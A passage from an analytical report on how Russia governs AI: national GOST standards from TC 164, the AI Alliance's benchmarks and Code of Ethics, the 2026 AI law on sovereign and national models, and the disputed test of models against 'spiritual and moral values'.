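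The announcement is undated, but its place in the website's numbering suggests it came before *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation* (2024), which the Alliance posted on 26 July 2024. AI Journey takes place late in the year, so Vedyakhin probably spoke at the 2023 conference or an earlier one.

By October 2026 the Alliance was developing a family of benchmarks called MERA and proposing common ways to compare models, according to Vedomosti's *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026). The article appeared in the newspaper's partner section and mentions the benchmarks in half a sentence, so it is weak evidence of how widely developers use them. It is also unclear whether MERA developed from the library that Vedyakhin announced.

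The six industry clubs work on common practices. In July 2026 the AI Alliance was also launching a showcase of members' AI projects and developing AFIINA, a method for estimating the financial effect of AI in any industry. If many large companies adopted AFIINA, it could become an informal standard without the consultation and committee vote that a GOST R requires.

### How does a benchmark score differ from conformity?

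A benchmark score compares models with one another, while conformity assessment checks one product against a written requirement. Suppose model A scores 72% on a benchmark and model B scores 68%. A is better at those tasks, but a hospital that needs 95% accuracy on a particular kind of X-ray still doesn't know whether to buy either. A small model built only for those X-rays might meet that requirement and still come last on the benchmark.

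Some standards, such as the one on managing data quality, have nothing to score because they cover whether an organisation follows a suitable process, which an auditor would check by looking at its records. A public declaration of conformity also binds the developer, unlike a high place in a ranking.

A benchmark could become part of a standard, but the drafter would first need to specify the version, the data, the scoring rules and a pass mark for a stated use, then take the text through consultation and a committee vote. The 22 state-funded standards with test data sets suggest that TC 164 was already producing something similar in 2022. The Alliance's library would therefore have partly overlapped with this work, but companies would have controlled its content.

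### Do large firms write the rules they will be tested by?

An example from Krylov, the Artezio consultant, shows how much the outcome of a test can depend on who writes it. Krylov told Shpunt that an average doctor diagnoses cancer correctly about 75% of the time, while in elite clinics the figure can reach 97%. A system that scores 85% beats the average doctor but falls well short of the elite clinics. Krylov was asking how to interpret such a result, but a company with that system would also benefit from drafting a standard that used the average doctor as its threshold.

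Krylov also expected funders and buyers of AI systems to require conformity with the standards. If they do, even a voluntary standard could shut out a competitor. Vedomosti raises a related concern that the whole framework of laws, standards and codes may become an extra barrier for teams without their own lawyers and computing power.

The sharpest recent argument was about a test outside TC 164. CNews reported in *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) that officials and companies were discussing in August 2026 how to check AI models against "spiritual and moral values", and that models would have to pass to gain national or sovereign status. Kommersant's *Яндекс предложил концепцию национального датасета для тестирования ИИ* (2026), citing a source close to the digital ministry, reported that Yandex had presented a concept for the test questions and reference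 answers. Yandex denied this, telling RIA Novosti (2026) that it had been one of several companies at a ministry meeting and had only argued that the contents of the data set should be open.

The open data set Yandex favors would let outsiders check whether the questions are fair, but developers could also train their models on the answers. According to Kommersant's source, some at the meeting wanted a closed set so that developers couldn't easily tune their models to pass. Business representatives objected that a closed test might be unreasonably hard and slow down development. Somebody proposed combining the two formats as a compromise. According to CNews, nobody had yet decided who would control the content, and the industry suggested a joint commission of officials, companies and experts.

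The Agency of Political News (2026), a partisan outlet, went further in an editorial, calling the 2026 AI law anti-competitive and designed largely to secure a duopoly for two Russian IT companies. The editorial shows that people in Russia make this criticism publicly, but it is poor evidence that the criticism is right.

Rosstandart's general position is that no single group controls a standard. Its head, Shalaev, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta in August 2026 that every GOST is the result of consensus among manufacturers, consumers, regulators and scientists. He was describing standards in general, in an interview that covered subjects from caviar to neural networks, and was not replying to critics of the AI companies.

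The list of drafters for the general AI standards gives Shalaev some support, at least against the charge that big companies wrote them. Scientists and state institutions are very well represented, while no consumer or patient organisation is among the drafters named for 2022. Such groups could still have commented on drafts or voted as members, but outsiders can't tell without a membership list and voting records.

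The concern is stronger for the farm machinery and synthetic data standards, where companies, or an association acting for them, wrote rules for products they sell or data they want to use. Their expertise was probably necessary. Rosstandart could make its claim of consensus easier to check by publishing who commented on each of these standards, what the drafters changed in response and how the committee's members voted.

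## How do the standards relate to the Code of Ethics and the 2026 AI law?

The AI Alliance developed the Code of Ethics in AI and runs the secretariat of the Commission that oversees it, but its part in the national standards is hard to trace. The Code and the standards are both voluntary and cover some of the same subjects, but neither formally depends on the other. The federal AI law of 2026 is binding, though it covers only large models and leaves most of the detail to the government.

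### The Code and its Commission

Leading Russian technology companies signed the Code, which applies only to civil uses of AI, at a forum on AI ethics in 2021. The Code has six principles, according to an English summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Under these principles, human interests and rights come first, those who create and use AI should accept responsibility, and people are answerable for what AI systems do. AI should be used only for its intended purpose and where it benefits people. Developing the technology should take priority over competition, and information about its capabilities and risks should be truthful.

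The clauses under these principles vary in strength. In the Code's Russian text, signatories "must" not allow anyone to use AI to harm people, property or the environment. The clauses on assessing impact and telling users they are dealing with AI are only recommendations. An organisation joins by applying to the Commission, which keeps a public register, and then appoints an ethics officer, preferably within two months.

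The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website lists 1,294 signatories. About 30 had joined soon after the first signing, and just over 400 had joined by mid-2024. Then 423 organisations signed at a single technology congress, roughly doubling the total. This growth shows that signing is easy, but it is poor evidence of how many signatories have changed what they do.

Andrey Neznamov, who heads Sberbank's centre for human-centric AI, chairs the Commission. The other members include Alexander Krainov of Yandex, Lyudmila Bokova of MTS and the Alliance's own first deputy director general, Stanislav Kulbyatsky. These four are a small minority of the 23 listed members, most of whom come from universities, the legal profession, public bodies and other firms. The Alliance therefore has more influence through the chair and the secretariat than through votes.

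The Commission also has members from RUSSOFT, HSE University, ITMO University and Moscow's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine, all of which have worked on AI standards. It can therefore draw on people who know the standards when it writes its recommendations, but there is no record that they reused text from one in the other.

### What does the Code say about standards?

Several clauses of the Code are relevant to TC 164's work, although it doesn't mention the committee or any GOST. The Code's terms follow current laws and technical norms, so a new terminology standard could change how people interpret it. The "AI actors" it addresses include people who develop AI standards, so a university that drafts a GOST could in principle sign the Code in that capacity.

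Under one clause of the Code, developers should use comparable information and a single method of measurement when they compare AI systems, which was also one of TC 164's founding aims. Another clause allows signatories to set up voluntary certification against the law and the Code, but the Code doesn't create a certification scheme itself. It would be hard to certify a system against a principle such as respect for free will without first turning the principle into criteria an auditor can check.

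The Code applies only to ethical matters that Russian law and "acts of technical regulation" don't already govern. It is unclear whether a voluntary GOST counts as such an act. If it does, each new standard removes its subject from the Code's scope, and the 2026 standard on impact assessment has already displaced the Code's clause on that subject. If only compulsory technical rules count, the Code and the standards both apply. The second reading seems more sensible, because under the first a company could ignore a voluntary standard and the Code wouldn't apply either.

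The Code also covers "strong" AI, which the general standard on trust, GOST R 59276, leaves out. The Code equates strong AI with universal AI, recommends that developers cooperate to prevent the threats it may pose, and calls for state control over its use.

TC 164 had planned its own technical report on ethics for December 2021. It is unclear whether that report was published. ISO and IEC published their report on the ethical and societal concerns that AI raises only in 2022, so a Russian version of it would have come out after the planned date.

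### Assessing a system's impact

Under the Code, a bank that wants to use an AI system to decide on loans should consider the social consequences and the effects on people's rights at different stages of the system's life, including when assembling the training data, and monitor the risks over the long term. For critical applications, the Code encourages an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, provided this doesn't compromise the system's security or the developer's trade secrets.

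That leaves the bank to work out how to do the assessment. The Code recommends developing a method, and the Commission has a working group to develop one. Anna Abramova of the diplomatic university MGIMO and Daria Chirva of ITMO University lead the group, and three of its eight members come from Sberbank, Yandex and MTS.

GOST R 72514-2026, in force since May 2026, offers a fuller procedure. According to the Institute of the Information Society, which drafted it, the standard has guidelines on when and how to assess a system and how to document the results. An organisation can build the assessment into its existing risk management. The appendices include a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a sample template. The bank might record faster decisions as a benefit and unfair refusals of people with short credit histories as a harm, then note who is affected and how it will respond.

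The standard therefore provides much of the method that the Code calls for but doesn't provide, and a signatory could reasonably use it to carry out the Code's recommendation. But a completed template doesn't establish that the system is acceptable, because the bank still has to decide how many unfair refusals it will accept.

### Transparency

The Commission issued recommendations on the transparency of algorithms in November 2023, based on its members' experience and views. The recommendations divide disclosure into three types: initial disclosure, disclosure as new information appears, and disclosure to a potential customer who is deciding whether a system is suitable.

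The Code recommends telling people that they are dealing with AI where human rights or critical areas of a person's life are at stake, and letting them end the interaction. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission calls disclosure desirable but opposes a universal requirement, because in many situations disclosure may be unjustified or the use of AI is already obvious. This view is easier to defend for a spam filter than for a chatbot that gives advice on debt, since the company running the chatbot would decide whether it was obvious that users were dealing with AI.

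GOST R 72515-2026 is a taxonomy, so it doesn't settle such cases. According to the Institute of the Information Society, which co-drafted it, the standard gives developers, customers, auditors and regulators common terms for information about a system's context, the system itself, the model and the data sets. It also sets out why each kind of information matters and what its limits are for different audiences. A hospital could use these categories to list what it wants from a supplier. The standard is meant as a basis for later transparency standards in particular industries, which could set a minimum for disclosure.

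| Subject | Document | What an organisation should do | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Code of Ethics | Assess risks and effects on rights | The Commission's working group on implementation | The Code names no penalty |
| Impact | GOST R 72514-2026 | Follow guidelines on timing, method and records | Nobody by default; a customer or auditor if they agree on it | Nothing by default; possible breach of a contract or public declaration |
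| Transparency | Code and Commission's recommendations | Inform users where rights or critical matters are at stake; disclose information to customers | The Commission's working group on implementation | The Code names no penalty |
| Transparency | GOST R 72515-2026 | Describe systems in common categories | Nobody by default; a customer or auditor if they agree on it | Nothing by default; possible breach of a contract or public declaration |

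Only the Code has a designated checker, but the standards are probably easier to enforce. A customer can write a standard into a contract and ask for the records.

### The Russian-Indian white papers

TC 164 has dealt with ethics and conformity assessment together at least once. It published white papers on AI in health care and agriculture with RUSSOFT and the Chamber for Indo Russo Technology Collaboration, after the three signed a memorandum and began work in 2023. According to HSE University, whose researchers helped write it, the report lists the tasks AI performs in the two industries, the products on the Russian and Indian markets and the relevant standards. It ends with approaches to ethical regulation that the two countries agreed on.

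The partners planned a pilot to develop quality metrics and requirements, including comparison with a human operator. They expected it to lead to common standards documents for both countries. After that, they wanted to set up a joint testing laboratory and promote their test methods at ISO and IEC. They intended to present the first results to the heads of the BRICS countries' standards bodies in summer 2024. It is unclear how much of this happened.

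All the planned metrics measure how well a system works and how safe it is. A diagnostic program could match a doctor's accuracy and still be used without patients' knowledge, and only the ethical part of the report would address that. The white papers cover ethics in the same document as performance and safety, but they don't make the ethical part testable.

### What does law no. 243-FZ require?

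The State Duma passed the law on 8 July 2026, and the official portal published it on 26 July after the president signed it, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law covers large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. It does not cover most of the other systems TC 164 writes standards for, such as narrow medical or industrial programs.

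Developers can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for a model. Either status brings state support and the right to train on lawfully obtained or openly available copyright works without the owners' consent. The government can also reserve some uses for these models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions. A Russian-controlled company must develop the model, and Russian-owned data centres in Russia must process users' requests and store the data. A sovereign model's developer must be able to reproduce the whole development process, while a national model may use open-source components, including foreign ones.

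Four law firms have published summaries of the law as passed, and none of them mentions national standards or TC 164. A brief reference could have escaped all four, but a requirement to follow particular GOSTs would probably not have. Even so, the law creates several openings for standards:

- Both kinds of model must pass a check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government will set the procedure.
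- Their developers must take organisational and technical measures to keep the model secure. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the law doesn't list these measures and expects later rules to clarify them.
- The developers must also set operating rules and keep technical documentation detailed enough for somebody to assess the model's safety.

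The government could fill these gaps by citing standards, which would make them compulsory for the developers concerned. For instance, GOST R 72515's categories for models and data sets would suit the technical documentation. The wording leaves room for argument over which standards are relevant, because the Russian word *bezopasnost* can mean "security" or "safety". Denuo writes of assessing "information security", while Pepeliaev Group writes of whether the model is safe to use. The choice would affect whether TC 164 or the information security committee was the natural source of a standard.

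On ethics, the law gives developers more than it demands of them. According to Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the support measures for developers of sovereign and national models include the opportunity to help draft ethical rules for using AI. Firm.One doesn't connect this with the Code, but Alliance companies are likely to benefit. The headline of Antipov's SecurityLab report (2026) on the revised bill matched Sber with sovereign status and Yandex with national status.

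The law's approach to labelling is close to the Commission's view on disclosure. Owners of large models must make it possible to add an AI warning to generated audio, images and video, and platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people label what they post. Neither rule requires users to apply the label.

### What the law leaves for later

By Vedomosti's count, the law leaves more than ten matters to later acts. These include the procedure for granting each status, the essential characteristics of a national model and the sectors reserved for approved models. Belkin (2026) reported for Vesti that in September 2026 deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko named education and public administration among the areas important to the state, but described where the models "can or must" be used as still undecided. Bely's *Промпт перемен* (2026), in the newspaper Izvestia, reported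 plans for common tests of AI products alongside the state support.

The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rules on labelling, copyright and developers' duties follow on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for approved models, other models already in use there on that date can stay until September 2032, provided the data remain in Russia. Violations will carry liability, but the authorities had not set any penalties by August, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

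BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) describes an earlier, broader draft of the law from March 2026, which covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems generally. Legislators later dropped its provisions on liability and its category of "trusted models". That category might have given the standards on trustworthiness a direct legal use, because someone would have had to define what made a model trusted.

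In its July 2026 statement, the AI Alliance said it had played a "key role" in drafting the bill by presenting a consolidated position for business. It added that the heads of its member companies belong to the president's AI task force and lead important working groups. This is good evidence that the Alliance took part, but the Alliance has a reason to advertise its influence, and it didn't identify any provision that it wrote or changed. The law did become lighter, as large companies might have wanted. But the presidential council on civil legislation had also criticised the draft for contradicting the Civil Code and undermining copyright, so the companies may not have caused the change.

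### Can a test measure "spiritual and moral values"?

The values check makes an ethical demand a condition for legal status, so officials need a way to decide whether a model passes. One proposal is the data set that Kommersant's source attributed to Yandex. CNews reports that the source said it came up at a 13 August meeting of a working group on AI regulation, and that a participant confirmed the account but said the project was still only a concept. Yandex denied having presented it.

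Like any benchmark, the data set would need scoring rules and a pass mark before it could serve as a pass-or-fail check. Its reference answers would also be much harder to justify than those in a medical test, because a biopsy can show whether a program was right about a tumour, but there is no similar way to check an answer about a citizen's duty to the state.

Whoever controls the content could therefore decide whether a model passes. Suppose two panels of experts each choose one answer to each of the same 100 questions, and agree on 80 of them. A model that matches the first panel on every question would score 100% under that panel's key and 80% under the other's. With a pass mark of 85%, it would gain national status only under the first panel's key.

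That control was still undecided in August 2026. The joint commission that the industry suggested would spread the responsibility, but the companies on it would help write a test that their own models had to pass. Putting the test through the GOST procedure would at least require public consultation and a committee vote, though the reference answers would be just as open to dispute.

### Are voluntary rules enough?

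The main argument for voluntary rules is that they can keep up with the technology. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) favour a "hybrid" of law, ethics and technical regulation over a single comprehensive act like the European Union's. All three work at Sberbank, and Neznamov chairs the Commission, so they are defending a system they help to run.

The dates give their argument some support. The Commission had recommendations on transparency by November 2023, about two and a half years before GOST R 72515 took effect and more than three years before the law's main duties begin. It has also issued guidance on driverless cars, recommendation services and digital simulations. Recommendations that turn out badly are easier to withdraw than mistaken legal requirements, which may stay in force for years.

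Neznamov and colleagues also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. They use these figures to argue that developers don't regard regulation as a major obstacle to progress. The figures could also mean that developers would tolerate firmer rules, and they aren't evidence that the people affected by AI feel protected.

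The case against voluntary rules is that nobody outside the system enforces them. Anyone can complain to the Commission about unethical use of AI and get a reply, but the Code gives the Commission no power to fine a company or order it to stop. The working group that assesses whether signatories follow the Code includes Neznamov, whose employer is a signatory. Companies also help write the detailed guidance for their own services. The AI Alliance's *The Commission for the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (2023) names an MTS employee and the head of the Internet Video Association as leaders of the group that drafted the guidelines on recommendation algorithms.

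Companies do know how these algorithms work, and public bodies and universities have seats on the Commission too. Concern for its reputation may also restrain a large bank more than a small fine would, but only if the public learns about violations. The Code allows signatories to publish a collection of the best and worst practices but doesn't require them to.

The Code also lets officials consider whether a company has signed it when they grant state support. This gives companies a reason to join, but without an independent check it could reward them for promising good conduct rather than practising it. A funder could reduce this problem by asking for an impact assessment under GOST R 72514 and having an outside auditor review it. The rules would remain voluntary for companies that don't seek state support.
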